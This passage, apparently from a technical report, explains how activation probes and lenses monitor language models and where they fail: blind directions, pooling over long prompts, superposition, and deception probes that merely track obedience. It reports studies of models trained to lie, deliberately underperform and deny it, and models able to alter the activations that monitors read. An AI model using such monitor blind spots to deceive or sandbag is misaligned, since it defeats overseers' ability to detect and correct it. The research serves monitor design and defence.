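The two answer scores contain almost no information about the object beyond its presence. With 2L scores, about 66 to 82 numbers, a probe identifies the colour as well as it can from the hidden state. With 15L scores, it also identifies the size and counts the background objects nearly as well as it can from the hidden state. The earlier argument about the output matrix explains this, since each score is one linear measurement of the last state and several hundred can contain much more information than two.

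The study also compared attributes mentioned in the question with those that weren't. Probes predicted both kinds above chance from the scores for variants of "Yes" and "No", and with high accuracy from about L/2 scores. They were more accurate on the mentioned attributes, so the scores contain more information about those attributes but also some about the others.

Some of the paper's summaries overstate its results. It says the hidden states predict nearly everything about the scene with near-ceiling accuracy, but for attributes of the background objects, such as colour and material, accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.87 across the three models, where guessing gives 0.50. It also says the two answer scores predict the amount of noise in the image with high accuracy, but they carry little information about it. Their error was 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 1.00 for the baseline and 0.01 for the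 hidden states.

A tuned lens trajectory for two tokens contains 2L numbers, so it is fair to compare it with 2L final scores. The final scores revealed the object's colour better in all three models, but the results for the background were mixed. Reading the intermediate layers through a lens gave no consistent advantage over reading more of the final scores. The hidden states were most informative at intermediate layers, but the lens scores for a single layer were nearly always most informative at the last one. The lens therefore loses information that the intermediate states contain, possibly because the researchers trained their lenses on text alone.

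The choice of probe also mattered. One test was whether probes could detect a person in a photograph when the question was about something else. Accuracy from the hidden states was 0.93 to 0.94. From the two-token trajectories, linear probes reached 0.69 to 0.75, but a small convolutional network, which can pick up patterns across neighbouring layers, reached 0.90 to 0.93. The trajectories therefore still contained information that the linear probes missed.

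A monitor that stores only the top few words at each layer would lose most of the information these probes used. Storing several hundred final scores for a fixed set of tokens would keep much more of it and still take less space than a full hidden state. The experiment covers only simple visual attributes and one-word answers, so it doesn't show that the same number of scores would reveal deception.

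Outsiders can exploit the same information. Some commercial services return the 20 highest scores for each token, so the team replaced all the others with the lowest of those 20. Accuracy on the object's colour in Qwen fell from 0.85 to 0.48, still four times the baseline. For a person in a photograph, accuracy was 0.58 to 0.62, compared with 0.50 for guessing. In tests on two of the attributes, 100 queries were enough to train a probe that beat chance, and accuracy began to level off at around 5,000 queries.

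## How a probe merges states that the model keeps apart

A lens compares a hidden state with one direction for every token in the vocabulary. A linear probe uses a single direction. It multiplies each entry of the state h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*score = w · h + b*

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The monitor flags a prompt when the score passes a threshold. In Llama-3-8B, the probe turns a state of 4,096 numbers into a single score, so many different states get the same score.

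### Blind directions

Suppose states have three entries, and a developer has one dangerous example, "build a bomb", and one harmless example, "bake a cake". A simple way to train a probe is to subtract the average harmless state from the average dangerous one and use the result as the weights w. For the states in the table, w = (3, 1, 1) − (2, −1, −1) = (1, 2, 2). The scores are computed with b = 0.

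| Prompt | State | Score |
|---|---|---|
| bake a cake | (2, −1, −1) | −2 |
| build a bomb | (3, 1, 1) | 7 |
| defuse a bomb | (1, 1, 2) | 7 |

A threshold of 2.5, halfway between the two training scores, classifies both training examples correctly but also flags "defuse a bomb". No threshold can separate the two bomb prompts, because they have the same score. Yet their states are √5 (about 2.24) apart, and the model can use the difference. For example, if its output matrix scores a token by the first entry of the state alone, that token's logit is 3 after one prompt and 1 after the other.

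The two states differ by (2, 0, −1), which is at right angles to w, since 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 0. Moving a state at right angles to w never changes its score, so the states that score 7 form a plane. In 4,096 dimensions, there are 4,095 independent directions in which a state can move without changing a linear probe's score. A nonlinear probe with a single output also merges states, but those with equal scores lie on a curved surface.

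Adding "defuse a bomb" to the harmless examples changes the probe's weights to (1.5, 1, 0.5). The scores are then 6 for building, 3.5 for defusing and 1.5 for baking, so a threshold of 5 classifies all three correctly. The state already contained the distinction between building and defusing, but the probe could fit the original training data without using it. The new probe has as many blind directions as the old one, though they are different directions.

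Barez and colleagues describe a test called amnesic probing, which removes from a state exactly what a probe reads:

*h̃ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w*

With the original weights, this edit turns the two bomb states into roughly (2.22, −0.56, −0.56) and (0.22, −0.56, 0.44), which still differ by (2, 0, −1). Researchers put the edited state back into the model and check whether its behaviour changes. If the behaviour changes, the model was probably using the information the probe reads. If it doesn't, the model may have a second copy of that information in the probe's blind directions.

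### How far apart two scores can be

When we subtract the scores of two states h and h′, the constant b cancels:

*score(h) − score(h′) = w · (h − h′) = ‖w‖ × ‖h − h′‖ × cos θ*

Here θ is the angle between the weights and the difference between the states. A cosine is never larger than 1 or smaller than −1, which gives the bound mentioned earlier:

*|score(h) − score(h′)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h − h′‖*

For the two bomb prompts and the original weights, which have length 3, the bound allows the scores to differ by up to 6.7. The actual difference was 0. The bound limits how far apart a probe can score two states, but a large distance between the states doesn't guarantee that their scores differ.

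The closest pair of prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama's final layer was 0.62 apart. A probe with weights of length 1 would give the two prompts scores that differ by at most 0.62, and usually by much less. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64, which would reduce the difference to about 0.01. Training turns the weights towards the differences that matter for the training examples, and the probe may separate states that differ in other ways by little more than a random direction would.

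Multiplying all the weights by 100 would widen the gap from 0.01 to 1 but, as noted earlier, would amplify noise just as much. If noise shifts each entry of the state independently by a typical amount σ, the score shifts by about ‖w‖σ. The gap divided by the noise is

*‖h − h′‖ × |cos θ| / σ*

and the length of the weights has dropped out. If the threshold is scaled up as well, every verdict stays the same. Only a change of direction can improve the ratio.

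### Combining scores across tokens

A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 states in each layer, but a monitor must produce one verdict for the whole prompt. It can either read only the last state, relying on the model to have collected the relevant information there, or combine (pool) the states or their scores. Pooling also merges prompts, because it gives some different prompts the same result.

If five of the 1,000 tokens spell out a dangerous request and each raises its own score by 4, the mean score rises by 5 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.02. Twenty tokens that each raise their own score by 1 have the same effect, so the mean doesn't distinguish an explicit request from a faint hint spread over a paragraph. Storing the average state and scoring it later gives the same number, because the probe is linear.

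Taking the maximum preserves the full rise of 4, but it also picks up high scores that occur by chance. If harmless tokens have independent, normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, about one token in 32,000 will score more than 4 above the mean. A threshold at that level would give a false alarm on about 3% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and on practically all of those with a million.

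Like an attention head, attention pooling learns to weight tokens by relevance, and long prompts dilute the weight on the relevant ones. If the five dangerous tokens are each rated 5 higher than the rest, they receive 43% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and raise the pooled score by 1.7. In a prompt of a million tokens, they receive 0.07% of the weight and raise the score by 0.003.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a compromise that averages the scores in each short window of neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. If the five dangerous tokens are adjacent, the average of a ten-token window containing them rises by 2. Averaging ten independent scores reduces the noise from 1 to 0.32, so the signal is about 6 times the noise, compared with 4 times for a single token.

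In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared such rules on requests for help with cyberattacks. The long test prompts surrounded a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Most of the probes had been trained only on shorter prompts.

| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
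|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The probes differ in more than their pooling, since the mean probe is linear and the others first pass each state through a small neural network, but the pattern in the results still matches the arithmetic. The last row shows that attention pooling can handle long prompts if the probe is trained on them, though this made training 22 times as expensive. MultiMax adds up the maxima of several separately learned scores. A version with 20 scores missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

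In shorter texts, the maximum has less of an advantage. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 17 concepts in three models, mostly on passages of 300 to 500 tokens. Mean pooling had an average AUROC of 0.770, the last token 0.764 and maximum pooling 0.748. Many of the concepts, such as academic tone, are spread over a whole passage, which favours the mean. However, Agarwal pooled the hidden states before scoring them, so the comparison doesn't directly test taking the maximum of token scores.

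*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares taking the maximum over all the relevant tokens with reading only the last one. The maximum was worse in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. Because the probes were fitted only to last-token states, the loss may come from applying them to earlier positions rather than from taking the maximum. The best rule can also differ between related labels. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while maximum pooling worked best for social and governance content.

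### More features than dimensions

A probe can also respond to properties it wasn't meant to detect. Interpretability researchers often treat a state as a sum of features, which are directions that each represent a property, such as "mentions a weapon". According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than its states have dimensions. If so, the directions can't all be at right angles, and a probe aimed at one feature also responds to others.

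Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart, and the state is the sum of the directions of the active features. The probe reads feature A, whose direction is (1, 0).

| Active features | State | Score for A |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 |
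| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 |

If at most one feature is active at a time, a threshold of 0.75 detects A without error. When B is also active, A's score drops by half and the probe misses it. When all three are active, they cancel, and no method could distinguish the state from one with no active features. The injectivity theorem shows that such exact matches almost surely don't occur between real prompts, but it doesn't rule out near matches.

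Real states have far more dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/64. The overlaps of different features partly cancel, so k other active features of strength 1 change the score by about √k/64 in total. Forty of them add an error of about 0.1, which is small compared with a feature that also has strength 1. With 4,096 of them active, the error is as large as the signal. A model can therefore use many more than 4,096 features, as long as only a few are active at once.

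A better probe can ease this limit but not remove it. A linear probe can tilt away from the features that interfere most, but this weakens its response to the feature it is meant to detect. A nonlinear probe can search for the smallest set of features that add up to the state, which again works only if the true set is small. A monitor might therefore do worse on a prompt that mixes many topics, even if the model represents the dangerous one.

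Superposition in language models is still a hypothesis. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can happen even when there are at least as many neurons as features.

### Present but not usable

Blind directions, pooling and interference can all hide a distinction that the states contain. It is tempting to measure how much they contain by training probes, but Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that we already know the answer. Let X be the text, Z its full set of states and Y a label, such as each word's part of speech. Then

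*I(X; Y) ≥ I(Z; Y) ≥ I(X; Y)*

The model computes the states from the text, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about the label than the text does. If the map from text to states is injective, the states also determine the text, so they contain exactly as much information about the label, regardless of what the model has learned about language. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that every state is unique and ignored rounding. The injectivity theorem has since established uniqueness for decoder-only models, under the conditions described earlier.

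A probe's average log loss is the uncertainty about the label that remains after the probe has read the state. Subtracting this loss from the label's entropy gives a lower bound on the information the state contains about the label. The most accurate probe gives the best bound, however complicated the probe is. For English parts of speech, the entropy was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT's states had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the states contain at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech.

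Their results also show how loose such a bound can be. In Turkish, the probe on BERT's states left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, while a probe on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, left 0.23 bits. They assume that BERT's states identify the word, which would mean the states contain everything that its fastText vector does. On that assumption, the probe failed to learn to extract this information because its training data was limited. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, but did not define "easy" themselves.

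Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. They fix a class V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. Each reader outputs a probability for every possible label, and it must be free to ignore its input. The usable information is the reduction in log loss that the best reader in V gets from seeing the input:

*I_V(Z → Y) = (lowest log loss without Z) − (lowest log loss with Z)*

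If the class of functions V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. For a restricted class, it can be much smaller. Suppose a state has two entries, each independently and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the label is whether they match. The state determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe gets 0 bits, because no weighted sum of the two entries gives a lower log loss than assigning each label a probability of 1/2. If a later layer adds the product of the entries as a third number, a linear probe can get the full bit.

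Computation can therefore increase usable information, but not mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, since someone with unlimited computing power could already recover the message from the encrypted text. For the same reason, a linear probe can work better on a middle layer than on the embeddings, even though the full set of states gains no information from one layer to the next.

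We can also use the definition to quantify the distance bound. Suppose dangerous prompts all have one state and harmless prompts another, 0.01 away, and the two kinds are equally common. The mutual information between state and label is 1 bit. If V contains only linear probes whose weights have length 1 or less, the best of them assigns the right label a probability of 50.1%, and the usable information is about 0.004 bits. Allowing weights up to length 1,000 raises the usable information to 0.99 bits, but only if the states are stored precisely enough for the amplified noise to stay small.

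Usable information is an average over prompts. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single examples, which is negative when the reader would have predicted better without the input. If half of all prompts are harmless and a probe gives the harmless prompt "defuse a bomb" only a 10% chance of being harmless, the value for that prompt is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.3 bits. A developer could use these values to find the prompts on which a monitor is confidently wrong.

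### Readers powerful enough to find anything

A more powerful method of reading hidden states might recover what linear probes miss, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong. The paper studies a method that tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The method relies on an alignment map, a reversible function that translates hidden states into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to represent the algorithm's variables.

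One test used sentences like the earlier example in which John gives Mary a drink. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated as the giver. The researchers trained the map with interchange interventions:

1. Run the model on two sentences and translate a middle-layer state from each with the map.
2. Replace the coordinates assigned to the variable in the first sentence with those from the second.
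3. Translate the result back into an ordinary state and let the model finish.
4. Check whether the model now gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

With an eight-layer neural network as the map, the swaps worked almost perfectly in Pythia 410M at every stage of training, even when the model's weights were still random and it couldn't do the task at all. A model with random weights hasn't learned an algorithm, so the map must have supplied one.

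Sutter and colleagues also prove that a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions: there are countably many inputs, every layer is injective, every layer has states that lead to each possible output, the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and the network solves the task. Injectivity makes the map possible because the state still identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated function can look up whatever the algorithm needs.

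The theorem doesn't cover whether a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. When the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, the learned map failed. By contrast, the success of linear maps rose at roughly the same rate as the model's own ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues thought this suggested linear representation, but they could not turn it into a formal argument for linear maps.

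When a weak probe fails, the information may still be present in a form the probe can't decode. A stronger probe might decode it, but it might instead compute the answer from the words of the prompt, which an injective state always preserves. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between decoding a label and learning to compute it, which is correct in terms of mutual information. Measures of usable information make the difference explicit, but researchers still have to choose which class of probes to consider.

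How much this matters depends on what the monitor is for. If the label is "asks for help building a bomb", a probe that infers it from the words is still useful, as a text classifier would be. Detecting deception is harder, because the developer wants to know whether the model represents its own statement as false. A powerful probe might independently classify "Paris is in Italy" as false, and would then flag an honest mistake as readily as a lie.

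### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) offers a way to measure how much a probe could have learned on its own. Hewitt and Liang train the same kind of probe on a control task with random word labels, like the one Li and Subramani used. The probe can solve this task only by memorizing the labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows their results for predicting parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an older recurrent language model.

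| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains only 0.1 points on the real task but memorizes far better, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 to 96.6) but less selective (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer, which helps a probe memorize.

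Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that memorize poorly. They see no reason to penalize memorization, which is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite.

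Control tasks also can't detect when a probe computes the answer itself using a general rule. A small neural network probe could learn to multiply the two entries in the earlier matching example without being able to memorize thousands of random labels. The probe would then be highly selective even though the model had never computed the product.

Controls are most useful when the developer has a specific shortcut in mind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task when patched into a run without that reasoning. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284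 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so their predictions relied on more than position.

A developer whose dangerous and harmless prompts come from different datasets could do the same by shuffling the labels within each dataset. If the real probe did no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it probably learned to recognize the datasets rather than the danger.

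## What probes for deception and dangerous requests catch and miss

Whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack depends on what the user wrote. Dangerous and harmless requests contain different words, so in exact arithmetic the model's internal states almost surely differ too, and a good enough probe could separate them. Deception depends on what the model takes to be true and what it is trying to achieve, so the statement "I ran all the tests" could be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another.

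For a model with fixed weights, the text still determines every hidden state, including whatever makes a statement a lie. But nobody knows the rule that connects the two, and the injectivity theorem doesn't imply that different lies leave a common mark. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary model that is only a huge table of stored replies. Each prompt leads to its own entry, and an observer might call some replies deceptive. But a classifier trained on the addresses of some deceptive entries couldn't find the others, because the addresses follow no pattern. In a less extreme example, a chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another, because its search finds them, without needing an internal feature that represents "discovered attack".

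A probe for deception or for dangerous requests can fail for several reasons:

- The state doesn't contain the distinction.
- The state contains it, but the probe gives both kinds of input the same score.
- The probe reads a layer or token where the distinction is missing or hard to read.
- The label is wrong, so the probe may have been right.

If a probe fails but a better one succeeds on the same states, those states contained the information. Showing that a state lacks the information is much harder, because a new probe might succeed where the earlier ones failed.

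### High-stakes conversations and cyberattacks

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* looks beyond dangerous requests to any conversation that could lead to significant harm, such as one in which a user asks for medical advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes messages, then removed ambiguous ones and those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort. They used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and trained probes on that layer. The six test sets came from other sources and included medical notes, posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

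The probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best one caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that would produce more false alarms than an operator could handle. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, then among a million conversations this probe would catch 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones and flag about 10,000 others, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. The researchers therefore recommend using it as a first filter, followed by a slower and more accurate check.

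They also wrote difficult prompts by hand, and the probe's errors on them seem to have different causes. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency". Llama can surely tell a delivery from an emergency, so the probe was probably relying too much on one word. In another prompt, the token "jammer" got a high score, but the probe gave most of its attention to "research" and "purposes" and classified the whole prompt as low-stakes. The high score directly shows that the state at "jammer" contained the warning and that pooling lost it. Pooling may also explain why the score fell when a request for instructions on harassing people followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

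Humour sometimes lowered the scores of high-stakes prompts too. The researchers suggest that Llama may have misread the user's intent, in which case its activations would not contain the distinction between high and low stakes. They didn't test this. Training a second probe on humorous examples would help, because if it succeeded, it would show that the activations did contain the distinction and the first probe had missed it.

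Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance significantly. The model and layer stayed the same, so at least part of the original error came from the probe's weights. Some of the remaining error may come from the labels. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by learning what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, even where those labels are wrong. Human annotators' labels largely matched GPT-4o's, but the probes did worse on datasets where the annotators disagreed with each other.

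Kramár and colleagues built probes for a narrower target, requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requests for help with an attack closely resemble legitimate requests from people defending their own systems, so the training data included harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks. The tests added kinds of input missing from the main training data, including very long prompts, automatically generated attacks and existing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Google used the findings to build monitors that now run on Gemini.

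The failures on long prompts described earlier came mostly from pooling, since a different pooling rule greatly reduced them. Attackers who adapt to the monitor are harder to stop, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. The activations probably contained the relevant information in these cases too, because a model has to represent what the user wants to give useful help with a dangerous request, even if the probe doesn't recognize it.

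Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using the probe alone for clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to a language model. They also cite 2025 and 2026 work by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues as evidence that probes are a promising way to detect misuse and jailbreaks with little compute.

### Early probes for deception

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. Sleeper agents are models that researchers have trained to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), the team built one of its probes from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answers "yes" and "no". They subtracted the state at "yes" from the state at "no" to get the probe's direction, so they needed no examples of the misbehaviour to build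 it.

It is unclear whether a sleeper agent deceives anyone. Smith and colleagues point out that it may simply be carrying out a conditioned reflex. In that case, a probe could read a strong signal in its states that the trigger is present, even if those states contain no representation of an intention to mislead.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built probes to detect strategic deception. They trained their best-known probe on true scientific facts, each preceded by an instruction telling the model to be either honest or dishonest. The probe, a linear classifier, used the model's activations on all but the last few tokens of each fact to predict which instruction the model had received. Their tests included role-play scenarios and a simulation in which a trading bot acts on an illegal tip and then reports to its boss. In their replication, von Klinski and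 colleagues used layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B.

The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, but Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens across all the harmless answers. When they set it from the average score of each harmless answer instead, recall on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

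A toy example shows how such a small change can matter. Suppose 98 harmless answers have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 3. A threshold just above 0 flags about 0.1% of the tokens but 2% of the answers. To keep false alarms to at most 1% of answers, the threshold must be at least 3, so the probe misses every lie that scores lower. The original study also reported that recall varied widely with small changes such as the choice of layer.

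Cooney and colleagues developed another probe, called Did-You-Lie. They ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the model's state at its "yes" or "no". The training examples include models that lie and then confess, and models that lie and then deny it, so the probe can't succeed from the answer alone. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, both this probe and the Apollo one worked better on more capable models. The test covered only models instructed or otherwise prompted to lie.

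*AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on AI agents that use tools under pressure. Its falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at one that flagged 1%. If both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would correspond to a detection rate of about 71% at 1% false alarms. The gap suggests that a few neutral turns score unusually high, though the detection and false alarm rates aren't strictly comparable because the first counts whole runs and the second counts single turns.

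For the *AgentDecept* result, Gemini produced the test runs, and the probe read layer 27 of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of them. The result therefore also doesn't show that a deceiving model's own states reveal its deception. Probing a second model in this way can be useful for auditing, but a deceptive plan that Gemini never wrote down could not have reached GLM's states.

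### Probes that learned to detect obedience

In Goldowsky-Dill's training data, the text after the instruction is the same for both classes. The probe therefore learns to detect whether the model was told to be dishonest, which may not be the same as detecting whether it is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues tested how much such a shortcut matters. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, each answering the same questions as a helpful assistant and as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A good probe should rank the correct answers above the false ones.

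In the first version of the test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the character's prompt alone. In the second version, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt, so only the answers differed.

They also built three tests for particular shortcuts. In the compliance test, the model might have to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, such as "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong one, such as "[11]", followed it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

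| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
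| MacDiarmid, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |

The MacDiarmid probe scored 0.046 on the compliance test, far below chance, so it was consistently tracking something, probably whether the model had followed its instructions. Most examples used to train lie detectors don't distinguish honesty from obedience, because an honest assistant is usually also obedient.

Like the older probes, the new one is linear. Its training data includes questions where the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, so the obedient answer is false. Its score of 0.976 shows that a single direction in Llama's states was enough to distinguish correct answers from false ones, which means the older probes had merged states that were distinct in Llama.

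This comparison is cleanest for the probe in the second row, which, like the new probe, reads the marker token at the end of the answer. The two differ mainly in their training data, though the new probe was also trained on an extra topic, the symbols of chemical elements. For the other older probes, the layer or token may also have contributed to the failure.

Two other tests, which used examples that made false answers more likely and prompts about people with false beliefs, gave mixed results. On Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie scored almost perfectly on all three shortcut tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. There must therefore be other shortcuts that the researchers haven't identified, and the new probe may rely on some of them. It scored at least 0.900 in both versions of the character test on all three models, but these were single-turn conversations with models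 of at most 70 billion parameters.

Some of these failures also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define lying as contradicting what the model says as its default assistant. By that definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would score badly, even if it correctly classified the character as sincere. A company that wants to protect users from falsehoods needs a probe that detects contradictions with the default assistant's answers, while someone looking for an intention to deceive might prefer one that tracks the character's beliefs.

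### Reading at the wrong layer or token

A probe's score can depend on the format of its training data and the token position it uses. An older probe was trained on plain statements about cities and translations, using the state at the last token of each statement. It scored 0.628 on the character test when each answer followed its own prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues retrained it on the same facts, presented as assistant messages, and used the state at the end-of-message marker. The score rose to 0.899. The facts and labels hadn't changed, so much of the original failure came from the format and position, though the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

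The usual way of choosing a layer can also mislead. Von Klinski and colleagues picked the earliest layer at which each probe did best on held-out examples of its own training task. For most probes this was near the middle of the model, but for two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes it would have been layer 4 or 5. An instruction to be dishonest is probably readable soon after the model has processed it, so an early layer can separate the training examples before the model has computed its response. Von Klinski and colleagues instead chose layers 22 and 36 for those two probes by testing them on a separate role-play dataset. A developer who validates only on the training task might miss this problem.

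### Lies that a model learned in training

Prompted lies are easy to collect, but developers worry more about models that learn during training to hide something. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some behaved as if the user were a woman, for instance by choosing feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Others deliberately gave wrong answers to mathematics questions in English and denied doing so.

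To check that the models held the beliefs they denied, the researchers kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the belief, such as "I do know the user is female". But the models had learned from examples that included such reasoning, so it might not reflect what they were computing. The researchers therefore tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks. Among the models that were supposed to know the user's gender, one version of Qwen acted on it in 60% of cases and the other in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar questions.

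The next table compares the models trained to lie with models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a probe flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The figures are medians.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
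| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The Apollo probe still tended to score lies above honest answers on the trained models, as its AUROC shows, despite its poor balanced accuracy. The balanced accuracy was poor partly because the researchers had set the threshold using ordinary assistant answers. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. Finding that threshold would require examples of those lies, which an operator is unlikely to have.

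Cooney and colleagues tested whether training caused the rest of the drop by giving an ordinary Qwen model a prompt describing the same secret about the user's gender. The Apollo probe also did badly on these prompted lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.68. It was trained on factual statements, and denying knowledge seems to be a different kind of lie. Did-You-Lie reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on the same prompted behaviour. The model's states therefore distinguished these lies, at least once the model was asked about them, so the Apollo probe must have been reading in the wrong direction or at the wrong token.

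Training caused the drop in Did-You-Lie, since the probe worked when a prompt produced the same behaviour. The researchers had fitted a new probe to each trained model, so an outdated probe can't explain the drop. Training on repeated denials may have weakened the model's representation of a denial as a lie, or moved it somewhere a single-layer probe doesn't read. The written reasoning still contained the hidden belief, and the states at the answer's tokens could draw on that reasoning. The information therefore probably wasn't lost completely, but no probe in the study recovered most of it.

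None of these models had been trained against a detector. In August 2026, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reported in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* that some models can alter the activations that monitors read.

### Why labelled examples of deception are hard to get

An experimenter can tell whether a prompt asks for a bomb recipe by reading it, but to label an answer as deceptive, they have to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do. Smith and colleagues identify three other explanations for apparent deception.

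Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a response to the name. To tell a reflex from a strategy, an experimenter can change what the other party believes and see whether the behaviour changes too. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a reflex.

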